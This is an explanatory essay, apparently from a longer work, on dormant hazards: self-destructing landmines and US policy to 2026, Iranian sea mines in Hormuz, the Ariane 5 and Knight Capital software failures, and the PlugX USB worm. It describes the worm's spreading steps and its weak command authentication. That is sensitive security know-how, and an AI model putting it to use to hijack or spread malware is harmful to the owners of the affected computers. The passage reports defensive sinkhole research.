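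Someone who comes across a dud mine can't easily tell whether it ever armed or whether its battery is flat. One antitank Gator failed to explode when testers triggered it, then activated when someone picked it up and shook it. The army manual therefore tells soldiers to treat any mine that outlasts its timer as unexploded ordnance. Bomb-disposal teams wait 22 days (the longest timer setting plus a 50% margin) before dealing with Gator duds, and then normally blow them up from a distance. The 1996 protocol requires minefields to be dealt with after the fighting ends, and it makes no exception for expired mines.

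In the harm model, a flat battery sharply reduces *p*, the chance that an exposed person sets off the device. It lowers the cost of clearance much less, because most of that cost comes from searching. Deminers have to search a field that may contain three dead mines about as carefully as one with three live mines, and the farmer may not be able to use the field until they finish.

The backup still greatly reduces the expected number of injuries. In the earlier example, an army covered one spot for three years with 37 short-lived mines, one after another. At the manual's failure rates of 2% to 5%, it would leave an average of 0.7 to 1.9 duds there, about as many objects as one long-lived mine would leave. If the batteries kept the share of working mines to the protocol's one in a thousand, an average of only 0.04 working mines would remain.

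### US policy since 2020

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and its policy on antipersonnel mines has changed with its presidents. In 2020 the first Trump administration lifted limits on using antipersonnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, but kept a ban on "persistent" mines, which lack self-destruction and self-deactivation features. *Landmine Policy*, the Department of Defense's announcement of the change, put the chance of an American mine staying active past its set period at 6 in 1 million.

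That figure is about 170 times better than the protocol requires. It is consistent with the proving-ground record, but establishing it with 95% confidence would require testing about 500,000 mines without a single failure. It also covers only active mines, not the duds an army would leave for others to clear.

The Associated Press reported that President Biden restricted antipersonnel mines again in June 2022. The restrictions made no exception for self-destructing mines, according to Landmine Monitor's profile of US policy, *United States*. But in late 2024 his administration promised antipersonnel mines to Ukraine under what it called a "limited exception", according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

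The second Trump administration reversed the 2022 policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy within 90 days and issued interim rules in a memorandum of 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025). These rules set no geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. They keep the ban on persistent mines and require every new mine, including antitank mines, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a battery backup.

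The interim rules on antitank mines and on hand-laid mines inside fenced areas are stricter than those in the 1996 protocol. The interim rules also require regular reliability checks on stored mines. But a footnote in the memorandum describes mines with both features as posing no "long-term hazard", which is hard to reconcile with the clearance work in Kuwait.

Hegseth also encouraged the military to buy systems that soldiers can switch on remotely when a threat appears and switch off when it subsides. Army reviews after the Gulf War had asked for mines like this so that friendly troops could pass through. A commander could switch off such a mine on the day its purpose ended, and the self-destruct timer would still limit its life if the command never came.

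The deadline for the new policy was 2 March 2026. A month later, Human Rights Watch was still asking what the current policy was, in a letter to Hegseth titled *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026). Under the memorandum, the interim rules remain in force until the secretary signs a replacement. Sampson (2026) reported in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* that the army has been testing an autonomous version of the Volcano, which can lay up to 960 mines over 32 acres. At the manual's failure rates, one full load would leave 19 to 48 duds.

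The letter followed reports that the United States had dropped Gator antitank mines on a village near Shiraz in March 2026, during its war with Iran. Independent weapons experts identified the mines from photographs, and Iranian state television reported several deaths, according to CBS News. US Central Command declined to comment. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) wrote in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* that mining the area around a nearby underground missile base would make military sense, but that they couldn't rule out that the mines were Iranian copies planted as propaganda.

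Supporters of the ban dispute that self-destruction makes mines acceptable. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, argues that the mechanisms often fail and leave mines dangerous for decades. The record from Kuwait supports the claim about failures better than the claim about decades of danger. When an army scatters hundreds of thousands of mines, a failure rate of a few per cent leaves thousands of duds. But most of these should stop functioning as mines within months, and nobody has published evidence that many remain live for decades.

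Mines would still be open to objection even if every timer worked, because an antipersonnel mine can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian, even in its first four hours. Amnesty International called mines "indiscriminate weapons" in its response to the memorandum. Self-destruction is also dangerous in itself. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that a Gator mine could explode without warning hours or days after the drop, near someone who didn't know it was there. If the Iranian reports are accurate, the deaths near Shiraz may well have happened before the mines were due to self-destruct.

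## Sea mines in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and before 2026 about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US officials say that Iran then laid mines in the strait. In June Iran signed an agreement that called for their removal. Unlike the army that left the mine in Hama, which had collapsed, Iran still existed and had promised to reopen the route, but it apparently couldn't find all of its mines.

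### Mine-laying in March

On 2 March an official of the Revolutionary Guards, which control the strait alongside Iran's regular navy, declared it closed and threatened any ship that entered. The first major reports of mines came eight days later. Bertrand reported a few dozen mines in *Iran begins laying mines in Strait of Hormuz, sources say*, citing two people familiar with US intelligence. The next day Landay and Banco (2026) reported about a dozen in *Iran has laid about a dozen mines in Strait of Hormuz*, citing two unnamed sources, one of whom said that most of the locations were known. President Trump said at the time that he had "no reports" of any mines.

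The Guards apparently laid the mines one or two at a time from small boats, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iranians Commence Mining in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). US forces said they destroyed 16 minelayers on 10 March, but one of Bertrand's sources estimated that Iran still had 80% to 90% of its small boats and minelayers.

The oldest kind of sea mine is a *contact mine*, which explodes when a hull hits it. An *influence mine* can explode without contact, because its sensors react to a passing ship's sound, magnetism or effect on water pressure. *Two Types of Iranian Mines Detected in Strait of Hormuz* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reported that US officials had described two types in the strait. The 300-kilogram Maham 3 floats below the surface, anchored to the seabed by a cable, and its acoustic sensors detect a ship about ten feet away. The 220-kilogram Maham 7 lies on the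 seabed in water up to 300 feet deep and is meant for smaller vessels such as landing craft.

### Mines their owner couldn't find

The United States and Iran agreed on a ceasefire in early April, and reopening the strait was one of its main terms. US officials then told the New York Times that Iran could not locate every mine. According to Chihi's summary of their account in *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?*, the laying was disorganised, Iran may not have accurate records of every mine's position, and currents may have carried some mines away. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said only that the reopening would take "technical constraints" into account.

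That remark fits the American account, but it could refer to many other things. The unnamed officials had an interest in making the Guards look careless. Still, the way the Guards laid the mines makes the account plausible.

If these mines had no receiver for a shutdown command, Iran could recall them only by retrieving them, which requires knowing where they are. One small boat can lay two or three mines per trip, according to the Stimson Center's *Five Things to Know About Iranian Minelaying*. Laying 80 mines, the usual estimate, would take 27 to 40 trips. On each trip, the crew would have to record the mines' positions under threat of air attack, and those records would have to survive the war. Losing the records from one trip would leave two or three mines unaccounted for, which could be enough to keep a shipping lane closed.

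Even a perfect record shows only where a mine entered the water. An anchored mine can drag its anchor, or break its cable and drift. Searchers have to cover about 0.03 square kilometres if a mine lies within 100 metres of its recorded position, but 3.1 square kilometres if it could be a kilometre away. They may also miss Maham mines, which deflect sonar, according to Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026).

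### Agreement and clearance

The US military began its own clearance on 11 April. *Mine warfare and mind games* (Finley, Toropin and McHugh, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials told members of Congress it would probably take six months. At that point Iran had spoken only of a "likelihood" of mines, and outsiders did not know whether it had laid any. In mid-June Iran still had not said whether it had, according to The Times of Israel's *Operation to remove Iranian mines from Strait of Hormuz could take weeks*.

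The agreement that the two governments signed that month seems to make Iran responsible for clearing the mines within 30 days. Around the same time, the tanker trade group Intertanko and the UN's shipping agency both said that about 80 mines remained in the main channel. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to give a figure. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval coalition's advisory service for merchant ships, had confirmed the position of one mine, according to The Maritime Executive's *JMIC Warns of Confirmed Mine in Hormuz as Uncertainties Continue*. The center told ships to avoid the main lanes and use a southern route along the coast of Oman, which it said was clear.

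The agreement broke down before the 30 days were over. On 11 July Iran declared the strait closed again, and three days later the United States reimposed the naval blockade on Iranian ports that it had lifted in June.

Small American teams kept working, mostly at night. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R), citing the Financial Times, reports that unmanned craft searched the seabed with sonar. When they found something suspicious, divers attached an explosive charge to it or a robotic craft destroyed it. On 27 August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, announced that the established shipping lanes were clear. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) notes that his claim was narrower than Trump's two days earlier, that the navy had dealt with every mine in the strait's international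 waters. On the day of Cooper's announcement, JMIC still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes.

Cooper didn't say how many mines his forces had destroyed, so nobody outside the military can compare the result with the estimate of 80. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) reports that three days before Cooper spoke, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said only Iran knew where the mines were. His statement amounts to an admission that there were mines, but it contradicts what US officials said in April about Iran's records. He also had a motive to make the claim, since it makes ships depend on Iranian permission. He didn't give the number of mines or their positions, and Iran had published neither by late June.

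The war was still going on in early December. US forces said they had destroyed two sea drones that were trying to lay new mines, on 29 November and 3 December. The Revolutionary Guards said that mines had hit five tankers on 1 December and three more on the night of 3 December and the following morning. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*, reports that nobody had independently verified that week's claims. As of early September, maritime authorities had not confirmed any mine strikes in the conflict. Central Command says that Iranian weapons hit at least one of the ships said to have struck mines, a Panama-flagged tanker. Calling an attack a mine strike would allow Iran to blame the captain for leaving the approved route.

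From the ceasefire until early July, the mines obstructed a reopening that Iran had agreed to. After 11 July, closing the strait was Iranian policy again, and any mine still in place served that policy. If each mine had had a working 30-day timer, all those laid in March would have expired by the end of April, and Iran would have had to lay new ones in July.

### How much of the closure was due to mines

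Mines were only one of several reasons for ships to stay away. The table shows when each of the main threats was present.

| Period in 2026 | Ships per day | Suspected mines in main lanes | Attacks on ships | US blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before the June agreement | 12–15 | Yes | Ceasefire | Yes |
| Late June | 25 | Yes | Ceasefire, at least one attack | Lifted |
| 16 July | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
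| 8–11 November | 34 with US help, plus roughly 5–15 others | Declared clear | Yes | Yes |

JMIC counted an average of about 138 ships a day in 2025, while other sources give about 125. The counts for 2026 are rough because many ships switched off their transponders. One tracking firm's figures work out to fewer than five crossings a day in early June. The estimate of 12 to 15 includes ships that reappeared in tracking data only after leaving the strait.

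Most traffic had stopped before the first reports of mines, so the Guards' threats and attacks must explain most of the initial closure. The mines probably mattered most in late June, when the fighting had paused and the United States had lifted its blockade, but traffic was still less than a fifth of normal. With the central lanes closed, ships had to use two narrow routes near the coasts, and Intertanko thought these could not handle the 60 ships a day it expected. Some owners may also have stayed away because they doubted the ceasefire would last.

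Attacks and the blockade explain the July collapse better than mines do. MarineLink's *US-Iran Attacks Escalation Chokes Hormuz Shipping* (2026) cites both as causes of the fall to three ships a day. Clearing the lanes then brought only a partial recovery. In November traffic was about a third of its 2025 level, and ships still faced frequent attacks. In its advisory of 12 November, JMIC (2026) listed four new incidents, attributing three to unknown projectiles and the fourth to an attack of unspecified type.

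The blockade seems to have had a smaller direct effect on other countries' trade, because it targets ships going to or from Iran. By 11 November US forces had turned back nearly 150 vessels. Even if they did all of this after 14 July, that is little more than one vessel a day, although other ships presumably never tried to get through.

Insurance is harder to treat as a separate cause because insurers set one price for missiles, seizures and mines together. By September, cover for a supertanker could cost about $10 million, up to ten times the pre-war price. A supertanker and its crude are worth about $300 million, so if the premium covered both, premiums at that rate would pay for one total loss every 30 voyages. Nobody has published how much of the increase was due to mines.

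### Closing a route without an explosion

Shipowners can't see whether a lane contains mines, so they have to rely on what others say. Emma Salisbury, a naval scholar whom Finley and colleagues interviewed, said "you just have to make people believe that you've laid mines". If the US Navy declares the strait clear, Iran can reply that the Navy missed some.

A search can make this reply less plausible but can't disprove it. Suppose there are 80 mines and searchers have a 95% chance of finding each one. On average, they will miss four. To get that average below 0.1, they would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each mine. In practice they don't know that there were 80, so after finding 76 they can't tell whether four remain or none.

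With a trustworthy list from the side that laid the mines, searchers would know where to look and when they had finished. Without one, they could remove every mine and still be unable to convince anyone that the strait was clear.

The harm model in the first section leaves out this kind of damage because it counts only the times a mine is triggered. If every ship avoids a lane, *E* is zero and so is the expected number of explosions, but the trade is still lost.

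Suspicion of mines deters shipping only up to a point, however. Scott Savitz, a naval researcher at RAND, predicted in April that shipping companies would eventually accept some risk because the route is so lucrative. Central Command said more than 4,000 commercial vessels had crossed under US protection in the months up to the end of November, despite Iran's repeated claims of mine strikes.

### The Hague Convention of 1907

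Governments dealt with lost sea mines long before they had rules for self-destructing land mines. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 both navies laid mines that broke loose and went on sinking fishing boats and merchant ships after the peace. Hague Convention VIII, signed two years later, responded with two technical requirements:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
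- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.

These are early examples of end conditions, and neither requires anyone to send a command. A simple mechanism can meet the second. An anchored mine pulls upwards on its cable, so a switch that stays closed only under tension can disarm the mine when the cable breaks.

Neither condition depends on whether the war is over. An anchored mine that stays in place may remain live for as long as its parts last. For those mines, the convention relies on governments, which must "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time and to remove them after the war. If governments stop watching the mines, they must also warn shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

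The convention covers only "automatic contact mines", which excludes both types that US officials described in Hormuz. The Maham 3 is anchored but reacts to sound, so the convention does not require it to become harmless if its cable breaks. The Maham 7 is neither anchored nor adrift, and it does not depend on contact. The older contact mines in Iran's stockpile do fit the wording, but the convention formally applies only if every country in the war has joined it. Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never joined. Many lawyers still regard its main rules as customary law that binds all countries.

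The 1996 protocol that set recording rules for land mines excludes anti-ship mines. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval officers, covers them. It requires navies to record where they lay mines, and it requires mines of any type to become harmless once they break loose or their owner otherwise loses control of them. But the manual is not a treaty and does not bind any government.

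## Old software functions that ran again: Ariane 5 and Knight Capital

Software doesn't wear out the way a mine corrodes in seawater or a battery runs flat. A function that nobody needs can stay in a program for decades and still run exactly as written when something calls it. Programmers call code *dormant* when it remains in a program but normally doesn't run.

Official inquiries describe two expensive cases. In 1996, a function that was needed only before take-off kept running and brought down the first Ariane 5 rocket. In 2012, a trading function that the American broker Knight Capital had retired nine years earlier began running again, and the company lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

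### An alignment that continued in flight

Ariane 5, a new European launcher, first flew on 4 June 1996 from Kourou in French Guiana. It carried four Cluster research satellites, according to ESA's *Flight 501 failure first information*, and broke up about 40 seconds after its main engine began to ignite.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track the rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, the system must align itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. This calculation works only while the rocket is standing still. After lift-off, the rocket's movement is treated as sensor error, so the results are meaningless.

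The alignment function nevertheless ran for about 40 seconds in flight, for a reason dating back more than ten years to earlier Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the units switched to flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown. If controllers halted the countdown in the next four seconds, they could restart it quickly, provided the units were still aligned. A fresh alignment took 45 minutes or more, so a short launch window might close before it finished. The engineers therefore kept the function running for 50 seconds after the switch to flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989.

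The function was set to stop after a fixed time rather than at lift-off, when it no longer served a purpose. On Ariane 4 the extra seconds did no harm. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and couldn't use the quick restart, but the project kept the feature "for commonality reasons". The board presumed that the engineers had not wanted to change software that worked well.

### A number too large for 16 bits

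The function calculated a value called the *horizontal bias*, a measure of alignment precision that depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a much smaller range (−32,768 to 32,767). On Ariane 4 the value always stayed within that range while the function was running, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

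The failure took less than three seconds. The times below count from the start of main engine ignition:

1. At −3 seconds, the units switched to flight mode, which started the 50-second timer.
2. At about 7 seconds, the rocket lifted off, and the alignment function no longer had a purpose.
3. At 36.7 seconds, the horizontal bias became too large for the backup unit to convert, and its processor shut down.
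4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data.
5. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. At 39 seconds, the rocket was flying so far off its normal angle that air forces tore it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The timer would have stopped the alignment function at 47 seconds, about ten seconds too late.

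The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80%. They believed that those three, including the horizontal bias, either had physical limits or a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Leveson's comparison of five accidents, *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, calls this a "very strange decision" and notes that the board gave no reason for it.

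### Why the backup failed too

The rocket carried two reference units so that one could take over if the other broke. They had identical hardware and software, and they sensed the same motion.

A backup does not protect against a defect that disables both it and the primary unit, as with the timer and battery of a self-destructing mine. Random hardware faults would rarely disable both units on the same flight, but a shared programming error that stops one unit whenever the velocity passes a certain value will stop the other at almost the same moment.

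The shutdown rule came from the same focus on hardware. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any *exception*, an error that a program detects while running. This is sensible if the unit is broken and a healthy one is standing by. On flight 501, the rule switched off two healthy units because of an error in a calculation that no longer mattered. The board thought the units could instead have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, which might well have saved the flight.

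In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop (2024) studied 55 software incidents, mostly in aerospace. In 85% of them the software did something wrong instead of going silent, and rebooting was rarely a remedy. Prokop recommends backup software that is simpler than the main program and differs from it, especially in its requirements and tests. But the backup can still share a mistaken assumption with the main program, and Leveson warns that the added complexity of redundant systems has caused accidents.

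### The board's recommendations

The first of the board's 14 recommendations was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off. The board added a general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed".

The board also wanted sensors to keep sending best-effort data, and it wanted project teams to include the trajectory in specifications and tests. In 1992 the project had decided to run its full flight simulations with software models of the reference units instead of the real units. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision, but concluded that a simulation with the real units could have detected the fault. After the accident, a simulation using the units' software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

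The board also recommended that reviewers identify every implicit assumption the software makes about the values it receives, and that they give the documents justifying the code as much attention as the code itself. The source code contained no explanation of why three variables were unprotected, and the board found that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption behind this choice from outside reviewers, though not deliberately.

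The aerospace journalist Tim Furniss reported that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million. The next Ariane 5 flew 16 months after the failure, according to FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit*.

### Power Peg loses its stop signal

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated Knight's losses. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a program called SMARS routed the company's orders. SMARS received a "parent" order from another part of Knight's system and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges to fill it. For example, it might split a parent order for 1,000 shares into ten child orders of 100.

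Power Peg, an old function in Knight's router, had a counter that added up the shares already traded for each parent order. When the total reached the size of the order, the counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the routing process so that another application could use it. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change, which left it able to send orders without detecting when they had been filled. The fault had no effect for seven years because Power Peg was not running.

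In 2012 Knight wrote new code for SMARS to handle a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A "yes" was now supposed to mean that an order belonged to the new programme, but it still meant Power Peg on any server without the new code.

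Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

On 1 August, some orders for the new programme arrived before the market opened at 9:30. Between 8:01 and the opening, an internal system responded by sending Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them.

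Other orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. It sent child orders continuously because it received no signal that the parent orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were filled, but did not send this information to SMARS.

Senior staff saw positions building up in one of the company's accounts when the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control over orders. The monitoring tool didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but not for SMARS.

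The technology team looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Orders marked "yes" then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Power Peg handled 212 parent orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned them into 4 million trades, an average of almost 19,000 per parent order, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own in the other 74. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have and some got worse.

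Getting out of these positions cost Knight over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. The error nearly bankrupted the company, according to *Preventing Crashes* by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman.

Most of the damage at Knight came from the missing stop signal. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would presumably have filled the 212 orders in its old way and stopped. Knight's function was therefore malfunctioning as well as outdated, since it no longer did what its builders had intended. The reference units on Ariane 5, by contrast, followed their specification even when they shut down.

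### What the SEC wanted Knight to change

The SEC's order lists violations of a rule on access to markets, but it also names several measures that could have helped:

- A second person could have checked the installation and found the missed server.
- Knight could have connected the error emails to its monitoring.
- A test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that the counter no longer worked.
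- Staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, installation procedures, automatic capital limits and incident response. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the rule.

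Knight had received a warning ten months earlier. After a disaster-recovery exercise in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate automatic price quotes when the market opened the following Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The company changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

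*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), a critique by a web operations engineer, argues that the SEC's order can't explain the accident. The SEC's job was to judge whether Knight had complied with SEC rules, so the order explains little about why the staff's decisions made sense to them at the time. The 97 emails stand out in hindsight, but engineers routinely receive many messages that don't matter. Reverting to the last working version is also a normal response to a fault in new software.

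This criticism is fair where the order explains why people acted as they did, but it is weaker against the SEC's point about automatic limits, which don't require anyone to recognise a warning or diagnose a fault. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. At that average rate, it would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. No person could have reacted that quickly, but an automatic cut-off at the limit would have stopped the trading almost as soon as it began.

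### Would removing the old code have helped?

On Ariane 5, removing the horizontal bias calculation would almost certainly have prevented the failure, because the software would not have had that value to convert. But the project couldn't have deleted all the alignment code, because the rocket still needed alignment before launch.

*Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005), which draws on a paper by inquiry board member Colin O'Halloran, places the fault in a separate "quick alignment function" that had no use on Ariane 5. The step that overflowed made little sense even on Ariane 4. The board's best guess was that this step dated from units with mechanical gyroscopes. When engineers switched to laser gyroscopes, they rewrote the software in another programming language but kept the old requirement. As far as Ladkin could tell, none of the original code remained. A search for old code would therefore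 have missed the problem, because the code was newer than the requirement.

Protecting the conversion or testing the units with the right trajectory could also have saved the flight, even with the useless function left in place. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview of the expert debate, reports Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer's argument that a different programming language would have forced programmers to handle the conversion error explicitly. Gérard Le Lann instead blamed the engineering of the system as a whole and thought the failure had little to do with software.

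If Knight had deleted Power Peg from all its servers in 2003, the flag would have had nothing to activate in 2012. But the accident happened while Knight was trying to delete Power Peg, in a single update that also installed its replacement and changed the meaning of the flag. A server that missed the update therefore kept the old function and received orders that triggered it.

Knight would have been safer deleting Power Peg first, confirming that it was gone from all eight servers, and only then installing the new code. Going back to the previous version would then not have restored Power Peg. Using a new flag would probably have prevented the accident too, since it would not have triggered Power Peg on the eighth server.

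Checking matters because the chance of missing a server grows with the number of servers. If a technician has a 1% chance of missing any given server, they will miss at least one of eight about 8% of the time. A second person who catches nine in ten of these mistakes would reduce that to less than 1%.

### The case for leaving working code alone

Leveson considers the Ariane project's reluctance to change working software "well founded" as a general principle. Changes often introduce errors, particularly when the people making them did not write the original. One of the accidents she compares, the four-month loss of contact with the SOHO solar observatory in 1998, began with mistakes the operations team made in modifying its procedures.

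Knight's history also supports the principle. Power Peg did no harm while unused, and became dangerous only because of changes around it, first to the counter and then to the flag. A company that hurries to delete every old function could cause similar accidents.

It can also be hard to know which functions are safe to remove. O'Halloran doubted that the Ariane engineers could have known early in the project that quick alignment would be useless, because later design decisions may have made it so. According to Kitchen Soap, engineers probably can't list every active and inactive path through their own software. Removing code also doesn't help when a program lacks a necessary check. Prokop judged in hindsight that additional code could have averted about 40% of the 55 incidents.

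A program's good record only covers the conditions in which it ran. Leveson goes further and argues that safe use in one environment provides "no information" about safety in another. That seems too strong, since years of use can reveal some faults that would matter anywhere, but it fits the Ariane 5 overflow, because no normal Ariane 4 flight could have produced a velocity large enough to trigger it.

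Leftover functions also give people more opportunities to make mistakes. In April 1999 a Titan rocket left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant for a software filter. The satellite's manufacturer had already decided the filter was unnecessary, but the project kept it for "consistency". Four of Leveson's five accidents involved unnecessary functions or functions running when nobody needed them. She studied only accidents, so we can't tell from her sample how often such functions run harmlessly, as the alignment function did on Ariane 4.

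The board's rule is a compromise that lets engineers keep a function in the program as long as they prevent it from running when it isn't needed. They still have to test this change, but it is usually smaller than a rewrite. If they move a program into a new setting, as the Ariane project did, they also have to check its old assumptions, even if they don't change the code. Leveson argues that this analysis would have cost far less than the failed flight, and that rewriting the software may be better if the analysis is too difficult or expensive.

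## The PlugX worm after its operators left

Knight Capital could have deleted Power Peg at any time in nine years, because it owned both the program and the servers. A *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, is harder to retire because it ends up on machines that its makers don't own and may not know about.

PlugX is a Windows program for controlling other people's computers remotely. Front companies linked to China's Ministry of State Security developed it in 2008, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. In 2020 a hacking group that researchers call Mustang Panda turned one version into a worm that spreads through USB drives. The worm contacted an internet address for commands, but the group later stopped responding there. In the talk *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe how, while working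 at the French security firm Sekoia, they took over the address for $7 and found tens of thousands of computers still contacting it every day.

### How the worm spreads without a server

On an infected drive, the worm hides the user's files in a folder and leaves a shortcut in their place. It then spreads as follows:

1. The user opens the shortcut to get to the files. This starts a legitimate program, which loads a malicious library, which in turn decrypts and runs PlugX.
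2. PlugX opens the hidden folder, so the user sees the expected files.
3. PlugX copies itself to the computer and changes the settings so that it runs at every start-up.
4. From then on, it infects other USB drives that people plug into the computer.

None of these steps needs a command from the operators. People spread the worm just by opening their own documents.

An infected computer also contacts the control server and copies certain documents to a hidden folder on the drive. This was a way to spy on computers with no internet connection, since a drive could carry the worm in and the documents out.

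A rule that shut PlugX down after 90 days without reaching its server would have stopped most copies soon after the operators left, but it would also have stopped the copies on the offline computers the worm was built to reach. A fixed shutdown date would have avoided this problem. The operators presumably had little reason to add one, because other people would have to deal with the leftover copies.

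In the harm model, once an army stops laying mines, the number of active mines, *N*, can only fall. For a worm, *N* grows as long as new infections outnumber those removed when people clean or replace their computers. Szappanos reported in *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* that this version first drew attention in Papua New Guinea in August 2022. By early 2023 it had also appeared in Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

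### An address for seven dollars

Every copy of this version contained the same IP address. In September 2023, when nothing at that address was responding, the Sekoia researchers acquired it and set up a *sinkhole*, a server that receives traffic meant for a malicious one. The sinkhole received about 1,000 requests per second.

Over six months, more than 2.5 million different internet addresses in over 170 countries contacted the sinkhole, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. In a one-day snapshot, about 15 countries accounted for over 80% of the infections, led by Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States.

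Both totals count addresses rather than computers. An office may share one address among many machines, and a home connection may change its address every few days. At 95,000 addresses a day, six months gives about 17 million sightings, so each of the 2.5 million addresses appeared on only about seven days on average. Changing addresses probably explain much of this low average. The daily figure is therefore probably a better guide to the number of infected computers, although it leaves out those that were offline.

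It is less clear when the worm's objective lapsed, because outsiders don't know exactly what it was. The Sekoia researchers suggested that Mustang Panda wanted intelligence about countries where China was investing in ports and railways. They also warned that after four years the worm could have spread everywhere regardless of its original targets.

The group itself was still active. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which an FBI agent swore in December 2024, lists European shipping companies among the group's targets that year. The group had apparently stopped using this server, and without the server it could no longer send commands to these copies of the worm or collect documents through them.

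However, SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that anyone who owned the server's address or could intercept its traffic could have used the infected computers for their own purposes. PlugX encrypts its messages, but every copy contains half of the key and the server supplies the other half. The program cannot verify who is running the server.

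The same weakness let outsiders shut the worm down. If its makers had required a digital signature on every command, a stranger who bought the address could not have hijacked the infected computers, but Sekoia could not have sent them a removal command either.

### Three ways to deal with the infected computers

The most cautious choice was to leave the worm in place and notify network owners. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, worked with Sekoia to give them details of infected computers, according to Senki's *PlugX Infections*. This carries little legal risk because nobody changes anything on a stranger's computer. But it depends on the owners to act, and someone has to keep control of the address for as long as infected computers keep contacting it.

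Sekoia could also use a self-delete command that PlugX's makers had built in. The same reply from the server triggers it on every infected computer. PlugX then deletes its files and start-up settings, stops running, and uses a temporary script to remove what is left. The FBI tested the command and found that it didn't affect any legitimate files or functions.

The command does nothing to infected USB drives, so a user can reinfect a clean computer by opening the same shortcut. Suppose, as an invented example, that each month 5% of the cleaned computers that are still clean become reinfected. After a year, 46% of the cleaned computers would have been reinfected. A server that keeps sending the command can remove these new infections as the computers connect to it, but a single round of cleaning can't.

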